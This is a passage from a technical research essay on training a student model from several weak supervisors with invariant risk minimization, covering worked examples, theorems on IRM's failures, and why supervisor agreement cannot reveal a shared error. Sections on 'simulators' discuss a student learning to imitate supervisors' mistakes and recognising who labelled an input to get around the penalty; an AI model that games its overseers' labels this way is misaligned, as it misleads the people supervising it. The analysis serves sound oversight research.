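A *private error* belongs to only one supervisor. In the second row, one supervisor favors bullet points ($b_1$) and the other favors formal language ($b_2$). Their disagreement is $b_1-b_2$, so the condition only requires the student to give both the same weight. Pooled training already does this, so IRM doesn't improve on it. Averaging alone reduces the private errors. With $m$ such supervisors, the pooled student's error is $1+1/m$, where the 1 comes from $c$.

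IRM does better than pooling when the private errors differ in size. If the scores are $a+b_1$ and $a+2b_2$, pooled training has an error of 1.25, which is worse than copying the first supervisor. IRM gives the first supervisor a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and its error is 0.8.

### Supervisors of unequal competence

So far, every supervisor's scores have followed the truth equally closely. In the third row, one supervisor scores answers perfectly, and the other's scores change only half as much for the same difference in quality. Their disagreement is $0.5a$, so the condition forces the weight on $a$ to zero. The only student left outputs zero for every answer, which is worse than either supervisor. IRM removes the truth, as it removed length, because the supervisors' scores depend on it to different degrees.

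The result is worse in the fourth row, where the two supervisors differ in competence but both favor confident answers. Only this bias stays constant between them, so IRM selects $c$ and ignores correctness completely. This could realistically happen with human supervisors, who vary widely in their skill at judging difficult work but may find the same kinds of mistake persuasive.

Small differences in competence do little damage when there are only two supervisors. If their scores are $a+0.5b$ and $0.8a+1.5b$, IRM selects roughly $1.06a+0.21b$, which has an error of about 0.05, compared with 1.01 for pooling. But $m$ supervisors can disagree along up to $m-1$ independent directions, and IRM removes all of them. If a third supervisor, nearly as good as the first, has the score $0.9a+0.5b$, the disagreements cover both features. IRM then selects zero and its error rises to 1, while the error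 from pooling falls to 0.70. A finite penalty reacts less to a difference this small, but it also leaves more of the length bias.

Rescaling the supervisors' scores to the same spread would make $a$ and $0.5a$ identical, but it would worsen IRM's result in the example where it did best. After rescaling, the supervisors $a+0.5b+c$ and $a+1.5b+c$ no longer give $a$ the same weight. The average of their rescaled scores then satisfies the condition, even though it gives $b$ 92% as much weight as $a$.

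Yes-or-no labels lead to the same difficulty. Suppose the student can compute the right answer to every question, while supervisor A is right 90% of the time and supervisor B 70%, with errors that can't be predicted from the question. A's labels are best fit by log-odds of $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ in favour of the right answer, and B's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. No single level of confidence is the best fit for both, and the IRMv1 gradients vanish together only at log-odds of zero, where the student assigns each answer a probability of 50%.

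*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) shows why. A classifier is *calibrated* if outcomes it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every environment is invariant, and that a simple transformation of any invariant classifier's outputs calibrates it in every environment. Their example is a model that gives patients a 90% chance of illness when the true rate is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another, which suggests that the model relies on something unstable. A truthful student of A and B would show the same pattern, but only because of who labelled the data. Wald and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the environment has no direct effect on the label, an assumption that fails by construction when the environments are supervisors.

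In practice, the student's confidence may collapse before its answers go wrong. For this truthful student, the confidence that minimizes the sum of the two risks plus the IRMv1 penalty falls gradually to about 75% as $\lambda$ rises towards 11, then drops abruptly to about 55%. The student still answers every question correctly after the drop. But the penalty would not weaken a student in this way if it learned a shared bias that both supervisors follow equally strongly.

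### What this means for simulators

If supervisor A's score is $a+0.5b+c$ and B's is $a+1.5b+c$, a student that simulates A has $\mathbb{E}[f^2]=2.25$ but $\mathbb{E}[f y_B]=2.75$, so it fails the condition. A simulator of A passes only if B's labels equal A's plus some further error unrelated to them. Passing is reasonable in that case, because A is the better supervisor.

A consensus simulator is much harder to exclude. Take yes-or-no labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and suppose, unlike in the previous example, that the student can predict each supervisor's answers from the input, mistakes included. With two supervisors, the average label is $+1$ or $-1$ where they agree and 0 where they disagree. This average is always uncorrelated with their disagreements, because

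$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_A+y_B)(y_A-y_B)\big]=\mathbb{E}[y_A^2]-\mathbb{E}[y_B^2]=1-1=0.$$

So the pooled student already satisfies the IRMv1 condition, and no other student has a lower average risk. Adding the penalty therefore does not change the student, whatever the supervisors' biases are.

In the earlier example of two supervisors who are each right 80% of the time and err independently, about 6% of the answers on which they agree are wrong. A student that simulates A fails the condition because $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is 1 but its correlation with B's labels is only 0.36. A truthful student with suitably moderate confidence passes with a risk of 0.64, and the consensus simulator passes with a risk of 0.32. IRM, like pooled training, chooses the consensus simulator because it fits the labels better.

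The penalty can rule out the pooled average in more cases when there are three or more supervisors, because the average then meets the condition only if each supervisor agrees with the panel as a whole to the same extent. Suppose two of the three supervisors are copies of one model. Pooled training gives the copies two-thirds of the total weight, but IRM gives them half and the third supervisor the other half. This helps if the copies share a bias that the third supervisor lacks, but does harm if the third supervisor disagrees because it labels carelessly.

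All of this assumes that the student can't tell from an input who labelled it, because otherwise it could simulate each supervisor separately. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) shows how little information a model may need for this. Its method gives the model earlier unlabelled inputs from the same environment. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that with enough of these inputs the model does as well as one trained specifically to predict that environment's labels. It presents this as an advantage because the model can adapt to a new hospital or city, but if the environments are supervisors, the same ability would let the model simulate each one.

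Partial recognition of the environments may be enough to get around the penalty. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that nearly satisfies the penalty, yet matches the invariant predictor on only most of the training inputs and the pooled solution on the rest. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the features memorize them. Giving every supervisor the same items would prevent this.

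### The best case

The approach is most promising when supervisors are diverse and have only the truth in common. The derivation partly supports this hope. Suppose every supervisor's score is $a$ plus some error uncorrelated with $a$. IRM then finds, without any clean labels, the weighted combination of supervisors with the smallest mean squared error among all combinations whose weights add up to 1. This is because every such combination has a mean square of 1 plus its mean squared error, and $g$ has the smallest mean square.

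Some of the weights may have to be negative. Removing length in the first example requires taking 1.5 times the less biased supervisor's score minus 0.5 times the other's. *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2014) studies a closely related problem, in which regression coefficients differ between groups of data and the goal is to find the coefficients that explain the most variance in the worst group. The solution is the point closest to zero among all mixtures of the groups' coefficients with nonnegative weights. IRM's solution is the closest point when negative weights are also allowed. *Magging* (2014) shows that one can compute the maximin solution by fitting each group separately and taking a weighted average of the fits.

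Meinshausen and Bühlmann's method keeps effects that are constant and drops those that change sign. In their illustration, one coefficient is always 1 and the other varies between −4 and 6. Pooling gives the second a weight of about 1, while their method gives it zero. For the supervisors with length biases of 0.5 and 1.5, however, their method would only match the less biased supervisor, with an error of 1.25. They also consider a solution of zero useful, because it suggests that an ordinary regression may mislead. If IRM's answer collapses, a developer could likewise take this as a sign that the supervisors have no stable signal in common.

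In the best case, the supervisors are equally competent and their errors have no common component. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, and language models in particular often make the same mistakes. When both hold and the errors specific to each supervisor are of similar size, pooled training does about as well as IRM. IRM has a clear advantage only when the strength of the bias varies across supervisors and their competence does not.

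### Evidence from models trained on conflicting sources

Research on how language models learn to tell true statements from false ones is relevant to the best case, because these models already learn from sources that contradict each other. The experiments use ordinary training rather than invariance methods.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) gives some support to the part about private errors. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When all the errors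 followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, and the small shortfall came from the length of the solutions. The exception was an unusual rule that corrupted only the first multiplication, where the model scored 55.6%.

Whether the model can predict the errors seems to matter. In larger models, Krestnikov fixed the set of possible wrong answers and changed how the training data picked one. With 474 million parameters, the correct solution scored 54.9% when the choice was random and 43.4% when it depended on a digit the model could see. The model still preferred the correct solution to the particular wrong one in the data, and the lower score may reflect less confidence rather than a preference for falsehood.

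Repeating a consistent error also makes the model more likely to prefer it. The model preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when that rule supplied 60% of the examples, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. If several supervisors share such an error, pooled training will tend to adopt it. Invariance would not favor the truthful supervisor even if only one other supervisor followed a consistent false rule, because the objective treats the two alike.

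Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that diversity is desirable. They suggest that a model learns to separate truth from falsehood because truthful sources share features, such as style, that make them recognisable as a group or "persona". They tested this with invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and several "agents" produced equations using one or the other, each equation marked with its agent. In one version, two agents were truthful about all four operators and a third was mostly untruthful. The model then extended another agent's truthfulness to an operator it had never seen that agent use. In the other version, each of the three agents was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The data still contained the true meaning of every operator, but the model's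 predictions showed no clear pattern, and it predicted that the most truthful of the new agents would be wrong.

The second version resembles a panel of specialists whose competence differs by topic, with each reliable in their own field. Every specialist is wrong on some questions, so the truth is not what they have in common, even if the panel looks ideally diverse. An invariance method would have the same trouble, because no relation between the true answer and the label holds for every supervisor.

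Joshi and colleagues also found signs of a persona in a real language model. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers on unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human ratings. They caution that this improvement may come from superficial features that accompany truthful text. The experiment also used training answers known to be true, which a developer with only weak supervisors would not have.

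If models find the truth by recognising reliable sources, hiding the supervisor's identity removes useful information. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements about which famous person each made-up name referred to. Each statement carried one of two random tags. Statements with one tag agreed with a set of questions and answers in the same data, while statements with the other contradicted it. After later training on new statements, the model relied more on those with the reliable tag to answer questions, although nothing in the new data showed which tag to trust.

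The effect was small and grew with model size. When asked directly for the person's name, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained. More importantly for weak supervision, the model could learn which tag was reliable only because the questions and answers served as a standard. If those answers had come from supervisors with a shared bias, the model would have learned to treat the tag that agreed with the bias as reliable.

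## Theorems on when invariant risk minimization fails

Most theorems about IRM assume that the labelling process is the same in every environment, so the failures they identify can occur even without differences in labelling competence. Some of these failures also occur when the environments are supervisors, but at least one disappears if all the supervisors label the same items.

### Too few environments

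*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* analyses a model in which the label $y$ is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment, and two groups of features depend on it:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same means and variance in every environment. The $d$ spurious features $z_e$ have means $\mu_e$ and a variance $\sigma_e^2$ that change across environments. The student has unlimited data and receives an input that contains all the information in both sets of features. The goal is to learn the *optimal invariant predictor*, the best classifier that uses only $z_c$.

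For linear students and $m$ environments, the paper proves two results:

- If $m>d$, every nonzero student that satisfies the IRM condition ignores the spurious features. This excludes degenerate cases, such as two environments with identical means.
- If $m\le d$ and the environments' means are linearly independent, some student satisfies the condition, uses spurious features and has strictly lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. IRM therefore prefers that student.

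In the proof of the first result, each environment constrains the weights of the spurious features, and with more than $d$ constraints, only zero weights remain. The proof of the second constructs a combination of spurious features that predicts the label the same way in every environment, using a direction $p$ for which $p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ is the same for all $e$. Finding $p$ means solving $m$ equations in $d$ unknowns, which is always possible when the means are linearly independent and $m\le d$.

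For example, suppose photographs of cows and camels come from two countries and have two spurious features, greenness and brightness, each with variance 1. For cows, the means are 1 and 0.4 in the first country and 0.4 and 1 in the second. For camels, the means are the negatives of these. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has a mean of 1.4 for cows in both countries, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both. If the animal's shape has a mean of 0.5 for cows and −0.5 for camels, with variance 1, a student that uses only shape is right 69% of the time, one that uses only the sum 84%, and one that uses shape and the sum 87%. All three satisfy the IRM condition, and IRM chooses the last because it has the lowest risk. In a third country where both spurious relations are reversed, that student's accuracy falls to about 26%, while the student that uses only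 shape stays at 69%.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that a certain number of environments is enough for linear students, but had not shown what happens with fewer. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* also checks its threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones almost 100%. When the spurious relations reversed at test time, IRM did about as badly as pooled training with fewer than six environments, but far better with more than six. However, training was unstable and often collapsed to the pooled solution without careful tuning of the penalty weight and learning rate.

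### Counting supervisors

Supervisors don't fit this model exactly, because their labels depend on the features rather than the other way round. But the numerical scores in the previous section lead to the same threshold. To remove $d$ biases of varying strength, IRM needs a weighted combination of the supervisors' scores in which every bias cancels and the weights add up to 1. These conditions give $d+1$ equations, so in general IRM needs at least $d+1$ supervisors.

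Private biases can make the required number of environments unreachable, because each new supervisor with a private bias adds a spurious dimension as well as an environment. If $s$ biases vary in strength across all the supervisors and $k$ supervisors also have a private bias, the total number of supervisors must exceed $s+k$. At least $s+1$ supervisors must therefore have no private bias. For example, twenty supervisors who each have one private bias and share a length bias of varying strength have 21 spurious dimensions. Adding more supervisors of the same kind still leaves more spurious dimensions than supervisors.

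Even when the threshold isn't met, IRM can greatly reduce the student's use of a spurious feature. Suppose all $m$ supervisors follow the truth equally closely. Half of them give length a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, and each has a private bias with a weight of 1. The algebra of the previous section shows that IRM's student gives length a weight of $4/(m+4)$, while the pooled student gives it a weight of 1. With two supervisors, IRM's weight is 0.67. With twenty it is 0.17, so the student still uses length, as the theorem implies, but its mean squared error is 0.22, compared with 1.05 for pooled training.

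Exceeding the threshold number of supervisors can also do harm if they differ in competence, because with $d$ biases, $d+2$ such supervisors are generally enough to force the student's output to zero, as in the earlier example with three supervisors. To rely on this theorem, a developer would have to know how many biases the supervisors have, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

### Students that behave differently on unusual inputs

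Counting doesn't work for nonlinear students, because they can use different features for different inputs. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves this with the student mentioned earlier, whose IRMv1 penalty is nearly zero. In each environment, the spurious features cluster around $\mu_e$ for one label and $-\mu_e$ for the other. The proof draws a ball around each of these centers, large enough to contain almost all the training data in its cluster. Inside the balls the student uses only the invariant features, but everywhere else it uses all the features, as the pooled student does.

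If the spurious features have variance 1 and the balls have radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d}$ with $\epsilon>1$, the share of training data outside them is at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d\,\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon=2$, this is about 4 in a million. The penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$, so the student looks almost perfectly invariant. But if a new environment's means are far enough from all the training means, nearly every input falls outside the balls and the student acts like the pooled one. If the spurious relations are also strongly reversed there, the student can be wrong on about 97% of inputs.

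The theorem shows that such a student exists and scores well on the training objective, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would reach it. Even if every supervisor labels the same items, the objective barely constrains the student on inputs unlike those items. This matters for weak supervision because developers want to use the student on problems too hard for the supervisors to label.

### The two-bit problem

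IRMv1 can also fail in a very small problem with unlimited data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces Colored MNIST to two features, each either 1 or −1. The first, $x_1$, represents the digit's shape and differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The second, $x_2$, represents colour and differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which changes between environments. The two features are independent given the label. Each environment is a pair $(\alpha,\beta_e)$, and the main example uses $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$ for training.

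The loss is half the squared error, and the student's output is $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Let $r=1-2\alpha=0.8$ be the correlation of $x_1$ with the label. The correlation of $x_2$ with the label, $r_e=1-2\beta_e$, is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The Kamath paper credits the following solution to Léon Bottou:

1. The IRMv1 condition is $\mathbb E[f^2]=\mathbb E[fy]$ in each environment, which here means $w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,r\,r_e=w_1r+w_2r_e$.
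2. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's gives $2w_1w_2r=w_2$. So either $w_2=0$ or $w_1=1/(2r)=0.625$.
3. If $w_2=0$, the equation in step 1 gives $w_1=0$ or $w_1=r=0.8$. The second of these is the optimal invariant predictor.
4. If $w_1=0.625$, the same equation gives $w_2=\pm\sqrt{1/2-1/(4r^2)}\approx\pm0.33$. Both of these students use colour.

The table gives the losses of all four solutions and of pooled training. The last column gives the losses in a test environment where colour usually predicts the wrong label.

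| Student | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.25$ | Test loss at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Optimal invariant predictor, also chosen by V-REx | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Chosen by IRMv1 | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Its mirror image | 0.625 | −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

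IRMv1 with a very strong penalty selects the solution with the lowest training loss, and that solution relies on colour more than pooled training does. (The paper lists a test loss of 0.28 for pooled training, but the predictor it reports gives 0.30, the value in Jin and colleagues.) V-REx with a very strong penalty selects the invariant predictor instead, because equal risks require $w_2=0$ or $w_1=1/r=1.25$, and any student with $w_1=1.25$ has a training loss of at least 0.28.

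The original IRM condition would also reject the two extra solutions. It requires that, for each value of the student's output, the average label be the same in every environment. IRMv1 checks only one average over all outputs, so errors at different outputs can cancel. Adding more environments that differ only in $\beta_e$ doesn't help. The IRMv1 gradient is linear in $\beta_e$, so if it is zero in two of these environments, it is zero in all of them.

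The extra solutions exist only if $r^2>1/2$, that is, if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. They do not arise in the original Colored MNIST, which used $\alpha=0.25$. Every nonzero student in the table gives the same yes-or-no answers, because $|w_1|>|w_2|$ in each case, so the failure harms confidence but not accuracy. In experiments with neural networks on the coloured digits, IRMv1 did about as well as pooled training in this case.

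In the supervisor setting, $x_1$ could be the correct answer, $x_2$ an answer's length and $y$ the supervisor's label. The extra solutions depend on the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is $r\,r_e$ and so changes between environments. If all the supervisors label the same items, that correlation is fixed. The subtraction in step 2 then gives $w_2(r_A-r_B)=0$ for supervisors A and B, so the weight on length, $w_2$, must be zero. This failure is therefore a reason to have supervisors label the same items or to assign items at random, but not to reject the approach.

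Even the original IRM can select a poor predictor when more than one is invariant. The same paper constructs environments in which two features each have a stable relation to the label on their own, but not together. The first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature because its training loss is lower, although in the worst case that feature does no better than always predicting zero. The choice among invariant students therefore depends on the training labels.

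### Fragility to sampling

Real datasets are finite, so measured relations differ slightly between environments even when the true ones are identical. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* illustrates the consequences with the three environments $(0.25, 0.1)$, $(0.25, 0.2)$ and $(0.25, 0.3)$. With these exact values, IRM finds the invariant predictor, which has weights of 0.5 and 0. The paper then imitates sampling error by changing the values slightly, to $(0.245, 0.105)$, $(0.255, 0.195)$ and $(0.251, 0.302)$. Now only the student that always outputs zero satisfies the IRMv1 condition exactly.

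A student that ignores $x_2$ must have $w_1=1-2\alpha_e$, which is now 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, and no single weight equals all three. With only the first two environments, a nonzero solution still exists, but its weights move to about 0.40 and −0.08. The third environment adds a third equation for two weights, and in general only zero satisfies all three. The changes in $\alpha_e$ are small, at most half a percentage point, which is the standard error of a 25% error rate measured on 7,500 examples.

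A finite penalty is less fragile. As $\lambda$ increases, IRMv1 at first gives similar results on the exact and altered environments, then abruptly drops to zero on the altered ones. $\lambda$ must therefore be large enough to suppress the spurious feature but small enough to tolerate the noise. The paper suggests that increasing $\lambda$ at a suitable rate as the dataset grows may solve the problem.

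If $y$ is a supervisor's label and $x_1$ is the correct answer, $\alpha_e$ is that supervisor's error rate. Three supervisors with error rates of 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% would ordinarily seem equally competent. Collecting more labels from them would not solve the problem, because it would only measure the differences between their error rates more precisely.

### Proposed repairs

In the two-bit example, no value of $\lambda$ makes IRMv1 select the right predictor, because the bad solution has zero penalty and a lower training loss. Starting from this failure, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, add the V-REx variance as a third objective and prove that this recovers the invariant predictors in every two-bit problem. The algebra above shows why in the linear case. The extra IRMv1 solutions have $w_1=1/(2r)$, but equal risks require $w_2=0$ or $w_1=1/r$,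 so no student that uses colour can satisfy both conditions.

Their method adjusts the weights on the three objectives during training. On a coloured-digit version of the failure case, it reached a test accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 76.8% for IRMv1 and 73.3% for pooled training. V-REx alone reached 82.9%, so most of the gain probably comes from the variance penalty. Weak supervisors also introduce noise between the invariant features and the labels, and Chen and colleagues concede that such noise can make the constraints too strong for any student to meet.

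In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) replace the IRM condition with its reciprocal, called MRI. IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same across environments, while MRI requires the average output for a given label to be the same. The practical version of MRI requires $\mathbb E[fy]$ to be equal in all environments. IRMv1 instead sets $\mathbb E[fy]$ equal to a quantity that depends on the environment ($\mathbb E[f^2]$ for squared loss), and Huh and Baidya attribute its failures to this dependence.

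For a linear student, the new condition is linear in the weights. In the two-bit problem it becomes $w_2(r_1-r_2)=0$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the values of $r_e$ in the two environments, so the extra solutions disappear. Huh and Baidya prove that the condition removes all $d$ spurious features in a broader class of linear problems, but it needs more than $d$ environments. On another coloured-digit dataset, their method, MRI, reached 86% test accuracy with ordinary penalty training, while IRMv1 reached 52%. With a better optimizer the two were about equal, at 90% and 91%, although MRI had a much lower test loss.

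This repair changes nothing when all the supervisors label the same items. The quantity on the other side of the IRMv1 equation is then the same for every supervisor, so IRMv1 also requires $\mathbb E[fy]$ to be equal across supervisors. The MRI student with the lowest average loss satisfies the rest of the IRMv1 condition, because rescaling its outputs cannot improve the fit. The two methods therefore choose the same student, and both have the problem with unequal competence.

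Jin and colleagues propose a similar penalty, on the variance of the correlation between the student's output and the label. They designed it for environments with different amounts of input noise, and they define the correlation with the "true label".

All three repairs assume that the labels are equally reliable in every environment. Chen and colleagues' proof keeps $\alpha$ constant, which for supervisors means equal error rates. Huh and Baidya assume the same label distribution in every environment, which fails if one grader says yes more often than another. With weak labels, all of these penalties can therefore disfavor the correct answer, as the IRMv1 penalty does. For the earlier pair of supervisors, who are right 90% and 70% of the time, the correct answer has a correlation of 0.8 with the first's labels and 0.4 with the second's if yes and no are equally common.

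## Why agreement among supervisors cannot reveal a shared error

Most of the failures in the previous section have a remedy, such as adding environments, changing the penalty or giving every supervisor the same items. None of these remedies helps with a shared error, because the supervisors' labels are consistent with more than one set of true labels.

### The shift argument

Let $t$ be the correct score for an answer, and let supervisor $e$ give the score $y_e=t+\delta_e$, where $\delta_e$ is that supervisor's error. Now take any function $h$ of the input, add it to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error:

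$$y_e=t+\delta_e=(t+h)+(\delta_e-h)$$

The labels are the same whether the truth is $t$ or $t+h$, so a method that has only the inputs and the labels will produce the same student in both cases. Li and Cai prove this as a lemma that also covers randomized methods and unlimited unlabelled data. The argument doesn't depend on the loss, the size of the student or the number of supervisors.

The two earlier supervisors give scores of $a+0.5b+c$ and $a+1.5b+c$, where $a$ is correctness, $b$ is length and $c$ is a confident tone. From these scores, pooled training learns $a+b+c$ and IRM learns $a+c$. The table gives the mean squared errors for four possible versions of the correct score.

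| Correct score | Supervisors' errors | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.25 and 3.25 | 2 | 1 |
| $a+b$ | 1.25 and 1.25 | 1 | 2 |
| $a+c$ | 0.25 and 2.25 | 1 | 0 |
| $a+b+c$ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The labels are identical in all four rows. IRM does better than pooled training if length is irrelevant to quality, and worse by the same amount if length matters. For example, the task might call for thorough answers, and the two graders might disagree about how much credit thoroughness deserves. Their disagreement wouldn't be evidence that length is irrelevant, but IRM in effect assumes that whatever the supervisors weigh differently is an error. Both methods keep $c$ in full, which is right in the bottom two rows and wrong in the top two.

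The argument also applies to yes-or-no labels. In the earlier example, supervisors A and B are each right 80% of the time and are both wrong on 4% of the items. If the correct answers to those items were reversed, every label would stay the same, but each supervisor would be right 84% of the time and the consensus simulator would be right on every item.

### What disagreement does reveal

Subtracting the supervisors' average score from each supervisor's score cancels the truth and leaves that supervisor's error relative to the average error. Li and Cai show that disagreements determine the sizes of these relative errors and the correlations between them, but not the average error. In the example, the relative errors are $-0.5b$ and $0.5b$ in every row of the table.

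The missing average error also affects how much to trust each supervisor. Suppose a developer combines the two scores with weights that add up to 1. The best weights are the 1.5 and −0.5 that remove length if the truth is $a$, but 0.5 and 0.5 if the truth is $a+b$.

### What the student inherits

Li and Cai study which supervisors a given student should learn from. Their student is linear in the labels, which means that training it on a weighted mixture of labels gives the same result as training one student per supervisor and mixing their outputs. A linear layer on top of a frozen network is an example. In the simplest case, such a student can represent some functions exactly and ignores anything at right angles to them. It inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest:

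$$\text{student's error}=A+\lVert\text{inherited part of the supervisors' combined error}\rVert^2$$

Here $A$ is the error that the student would have with correct labels. A supervisor's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is for training the student. Suppose the student can represent $u$ but not $v$, where $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated and each has size 1. If one supervisor's error is $u+v$ and another's is $2v$, the second is less accurate, with a squared error of 4 compared with 2. Averaging the two with any positive weight on the second gives less accurate labels than using the first alone. But a student trained only on the second supervisor's labels inherits none of its error, because the student cannot represent $v$.

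If the two supervisors' errors are $u+v$ and $u-v$, averaging their labels reduces the squared error from 2 to 1. The student does not become more accurate, because it would have filtered out $v$ anyway and it learns the shared error $u$ however the labels are weighted. Averaging can therefore improve the labels without improving the student when it cancels only errors that the student could not have learned.

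Weighting supervisors by their own errors can make the student's error much larger. In a construction from Li and Cai's proof, one supervisor has a learnable error of 0.01 and an unlearnable error of 100, while the other has a learnable error of 1 and an unlearnable error of 0.01. The weights that minimize the error of the combined labels put 99% on the second supervisor. The student then has an error of about 0.98, compared with 0.01 under the best weights. An invariance penalty on the same kind of student largely avoids this mistake. The penalty depends on how the student's output correlates with the supervisors' disagreements, and the part of a disagreement that the student can't represent is uncorrelated with its output.

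### Two worlds with the same labels

Li and Cai then give an example in which unlabelled data cannot determine which weights are best. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The supervisors' scores are $2u+z+v$ and $-2u+z-v$, and the truth is either $0.5u+v$ or its negative.

With weight $w$ on the first supervisor and $1-w$ on the second, the student learns $(4w-2)u+z$. Its error is $2+(4w-2.5)^2$ in the first world and $2+(4w-1.5)^2$ in the second, so the best weights are (5/8, 3/8) in the first world and (3/8, 5/8) in the second. Whether training a student helps at all is also undetermined. A student trained on the first supervisor alone has a higher error than that supervisor in the first world (4.25 versus 3.25) but a lower error in the second (8.25 versus 11.25).

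Any method without clean labels must choose the same weights in both worlds, or draw them from the same distribution, so its expected excess error is 0.25 or more in at least one world. Equal weights achieve this limit, so a developer who uses them loses little by not knowing which world is real. The shared error $z$ adds more, 1 in either world, because both supervisors make it and any weights that add up to 1 keep it in full. Pooled training and IRM both learn only $z$, which gives an error of 2.25, while a student that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.25. The supervisors in this example are very poor. The example proves that the weights can be impossible to determine, but it does not show how often this matters in practice.

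Knowing how the supervisors learned reduces the ambiguity. If each supervisor is the best possible fit to the truth on its own known features, their labels determine all of the truth except the part outside all of their features. But that missing part can still decide which supervisor is better to learn from. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the truth is either $u+v+2z$ or $u+v-2z$, one supervisor learns $u$ perfectly and the other learns $v$. Both supervisors have an error of 5 whichever truth holds. If weights can't be negative, the student should learn only from the first supervisor under one truth and only from the second under the other. Li and Cai place language-model supervisors in the harder case, where no equations describing how the supervisors learned are available.

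### What clean labels add

Clean labels, which are known to be correct, can distinguish the two worlds, and it doesn't take many of them to choose weights. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ clean labels on randomly drawn items, Li and Cai prove that the expected excess error from choosing the weights is at most

$$\frac{v_0^2\,(m-1)}{n}$$

where $v_0^2$ bounds the mean square of the clean labels at any given input. With five supervisors and $v_0^2=1$, 400 clean labels bring this bound down to 0.01. The size of the student doesn't appear, because the choice depends only on the $m-1$ differences between the students that the supervisors would produce. Li and Cai also prove a lower bound that shrinks at the same rate, though with a much smaller constant. In their simulations, the excess error multiplied by $n$ and divided by the noise variance was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 when the number of unresolved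 directions was 2, 4 and 8, close to what the theory predicts.

Few of these labels are needed because they only choose among mixtures of the supervisors. In the two-world example, they lower the error from 2.25 towards 2 but remove none of the error caused by $z$. Removing a shared error requires a further correction that the developer fits to the clean labels. If someone already suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for confident answers, the correction may require estimating only one more number. If no one does, the correction could be any function that the student can represent, and the number of clean labels needed again depends on the student's size.

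With enough clean labels, it is better to train on them alone. Li and Cai estimate that choosing weights for the supervisors loses its advantage when the number of clean labels $n$ reaches about $\sigma^2(d_{\text{eff}}-d)/R$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of the clean labels, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of features the student has to learn, $d$ is the number of unresolved differences between supervisors (at most $m-1$), and $R$ is the excess error of the best mixture. If a shared error leaves $R=1$, with $\sigma^2=1$ and $d_{\text{eff}}=1{,}000$, the weak supervisors are worth using up to about 1,000 clean labels. If $R=0.01$, they are worth using up to about 100,000.

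A random sample of clean labels can also miss a rare shared error. If the error affects one item in a thousand, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of including no affected item. Clean labels may also contain errors. If their average error varies with the input in an unknown way, the shift argument applies to them too, since adding $h$ to the truth and subtracting it from that error changes nothing observable. This is a serious problem when the tasks are too hard for people to check, because the "clean" labels would then come from someone who shares many of the supervisors' weaknesses.

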